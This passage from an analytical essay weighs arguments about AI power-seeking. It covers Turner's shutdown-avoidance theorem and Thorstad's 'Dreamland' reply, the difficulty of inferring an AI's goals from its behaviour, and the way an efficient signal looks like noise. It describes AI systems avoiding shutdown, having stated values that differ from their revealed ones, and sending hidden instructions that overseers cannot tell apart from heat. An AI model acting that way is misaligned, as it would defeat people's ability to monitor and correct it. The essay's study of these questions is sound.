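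This objection is strong against anyone who infers that an action is likely just because it would be useful. But Thorstad's scruples are final goals that compete with getting rich, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no such scruples. The objection should therefore reassure us only to the extent that we have reason to expect AIs to have them.

Thorstad points out that language models understand morality much better than the simple systems in many examples of AI going wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to test cancer cures as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is only weak evidence of what it would do, since Mazeika and colleagues reported that the values implied by GPT-4o's choices can conflict with those it states.

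Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AIs would seek power. The best known, a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, depends on counting possible goals. In a simplified version, a patient agent can end up permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If every ranking of the states is equally likely, being switched off ranks first one time in ten. Most goals would therefore give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

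Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine states outside it, a Dreamland state is first in about 91% of rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could say that a real agent would see little difference between the 90 states. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original conclusion about the off switch loses its support.

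This is a serious problem for the counting argument, because the argument's result depends on how finely the observer divides up the world, much as description complexity depends on the language used. The problem doesn't refute the simpler point that an agent usually can't finish its work after someone switches it off. We can reasonably expect an agent not to waste resources it could use, even if we don't know its goal, but we need to know a lot more to predict that it will take everyone else's resources.

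### Inferring goals from behaviour

People who don't know a system's goal could try to infer it from the simplest explanation of the system's behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this may fail. The paper is about an AI that tries to learn what humans want, but people watching an AI face the same problem.

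Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent's behaviour with a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For example, a father who loses every game of chess against his daughter may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win and lose on purpose.

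| What he wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | He plays badly |
| To lose | He is good at losing |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule for every position |
| To follow the rule | He always makes the move he most wants to make |
| To break the rule | He always makes the move he least wants to make |

If the details are filled in properly, all five explanations predict exactly the same moves, so watching more games won't help us choose between them. The second explanation reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour. The reversal takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

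The last three explanations are absurd, but in any reasonable programming language they are close to the simplest possible. Any explanation has to produce the father's moves, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces them. Each of the absurd explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer. It has to specify exactly how the person's judgement goes wrong, which can be very complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds.

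One critic replies that this argument would also show that Occam's razor fails in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could always replace these with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. The critic also suggests that the sensible explanation might be the shortest one. If the father really wants to win but plays badly, the shortest program for his moves might represent his goal and his weaknesses. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because each would contain this program plus a few more lines.

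The critic is right that the conjecture needs a better argument. A sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest available. But this case differs from physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions. Someone who wants to help the father has to know which explanation is right, because the father would welcome chess lessons only if he wanted to win. The difference of a few lines is also a poor basis for choosing between them, because the reversed explanation might be shorter in a language designed for agents that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

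Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what agents want or what counts as a mistake, and that they can't get these from behaviour alone. People already share many such assumptions about each other. For a superintelligent system, an observer might assume efficiency. On that assumption, a superhuman chess program that keeps losing to a child is probably trying to lose. But if the system isn't efficient, the observer will mistake its errors for its goals.

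If instrumental convergence is true, even an efficient agent's behaviour may reveal little about its goal, because the actions that are easiest to predict without knowing the goal are also the least useful for identifying it. If almost any goal would give a system reason to collect money and information, we learn almost nothing about its goal by watching it collect them.

### A signal that looks like noise

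Sometimes people could recognise that something has a purpose without knowing what the purpose is. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of a giant alien machine. If we found hard metal pipes and superconducting cables inside it, we could infer that intelligent beings had designed it to move materials and electricity. But purposeful activity doesn't always leave such clues.

Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s showed that an optimally efficient message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know its code. This is because patterns waste space. In English, the letter after a "q" is nearly always "u", so the "u" adds almost no information and an efficient code would leave it out. Similarly, a binary digit can carry a full bit only if 0 and 1 are equally likely. If 90% of the digits are 0, each carries at most 0.47 bits on average.

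Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004) apply this idea to light and radio waves in *The physical limits of communication*, working out how to send the most information with a fixed amount of energy. Shannon's formula for information has the same form as the formula for entropy in physics, and the radiation with the most entropy for a given energy is blackbody radiation, which an ideal warm object gives off. The most efficient signal therefore looks exactly like blackbody radiation to anyone who doesn't know the code. If they could find a pattern that distinguished the two, the sender could have sent more information with the same energy.

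The more power the sender uses, the hotter the imaginary object appears. A one-watt transmitter could send at most about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second to a receiver one metre away, if each had an area of one square metre. Lachmann and colleagues call their work a thought experiment because they derive this limit without showing how to build a transmitter that reaches it.

An efficient message has a purpose even though, unlike the padlock codes from the secret cipher, it may have no description shorter than itself. Ordinary warm objects give off the same radiation, so apparent disorder isn't evidence for or against a system having a purpose.

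The result also applies only to messages. A superintelligent system might send its machines instructions that nobody else could distinguish from heat, but if the machines used them to build a power station, people could still see the power station.
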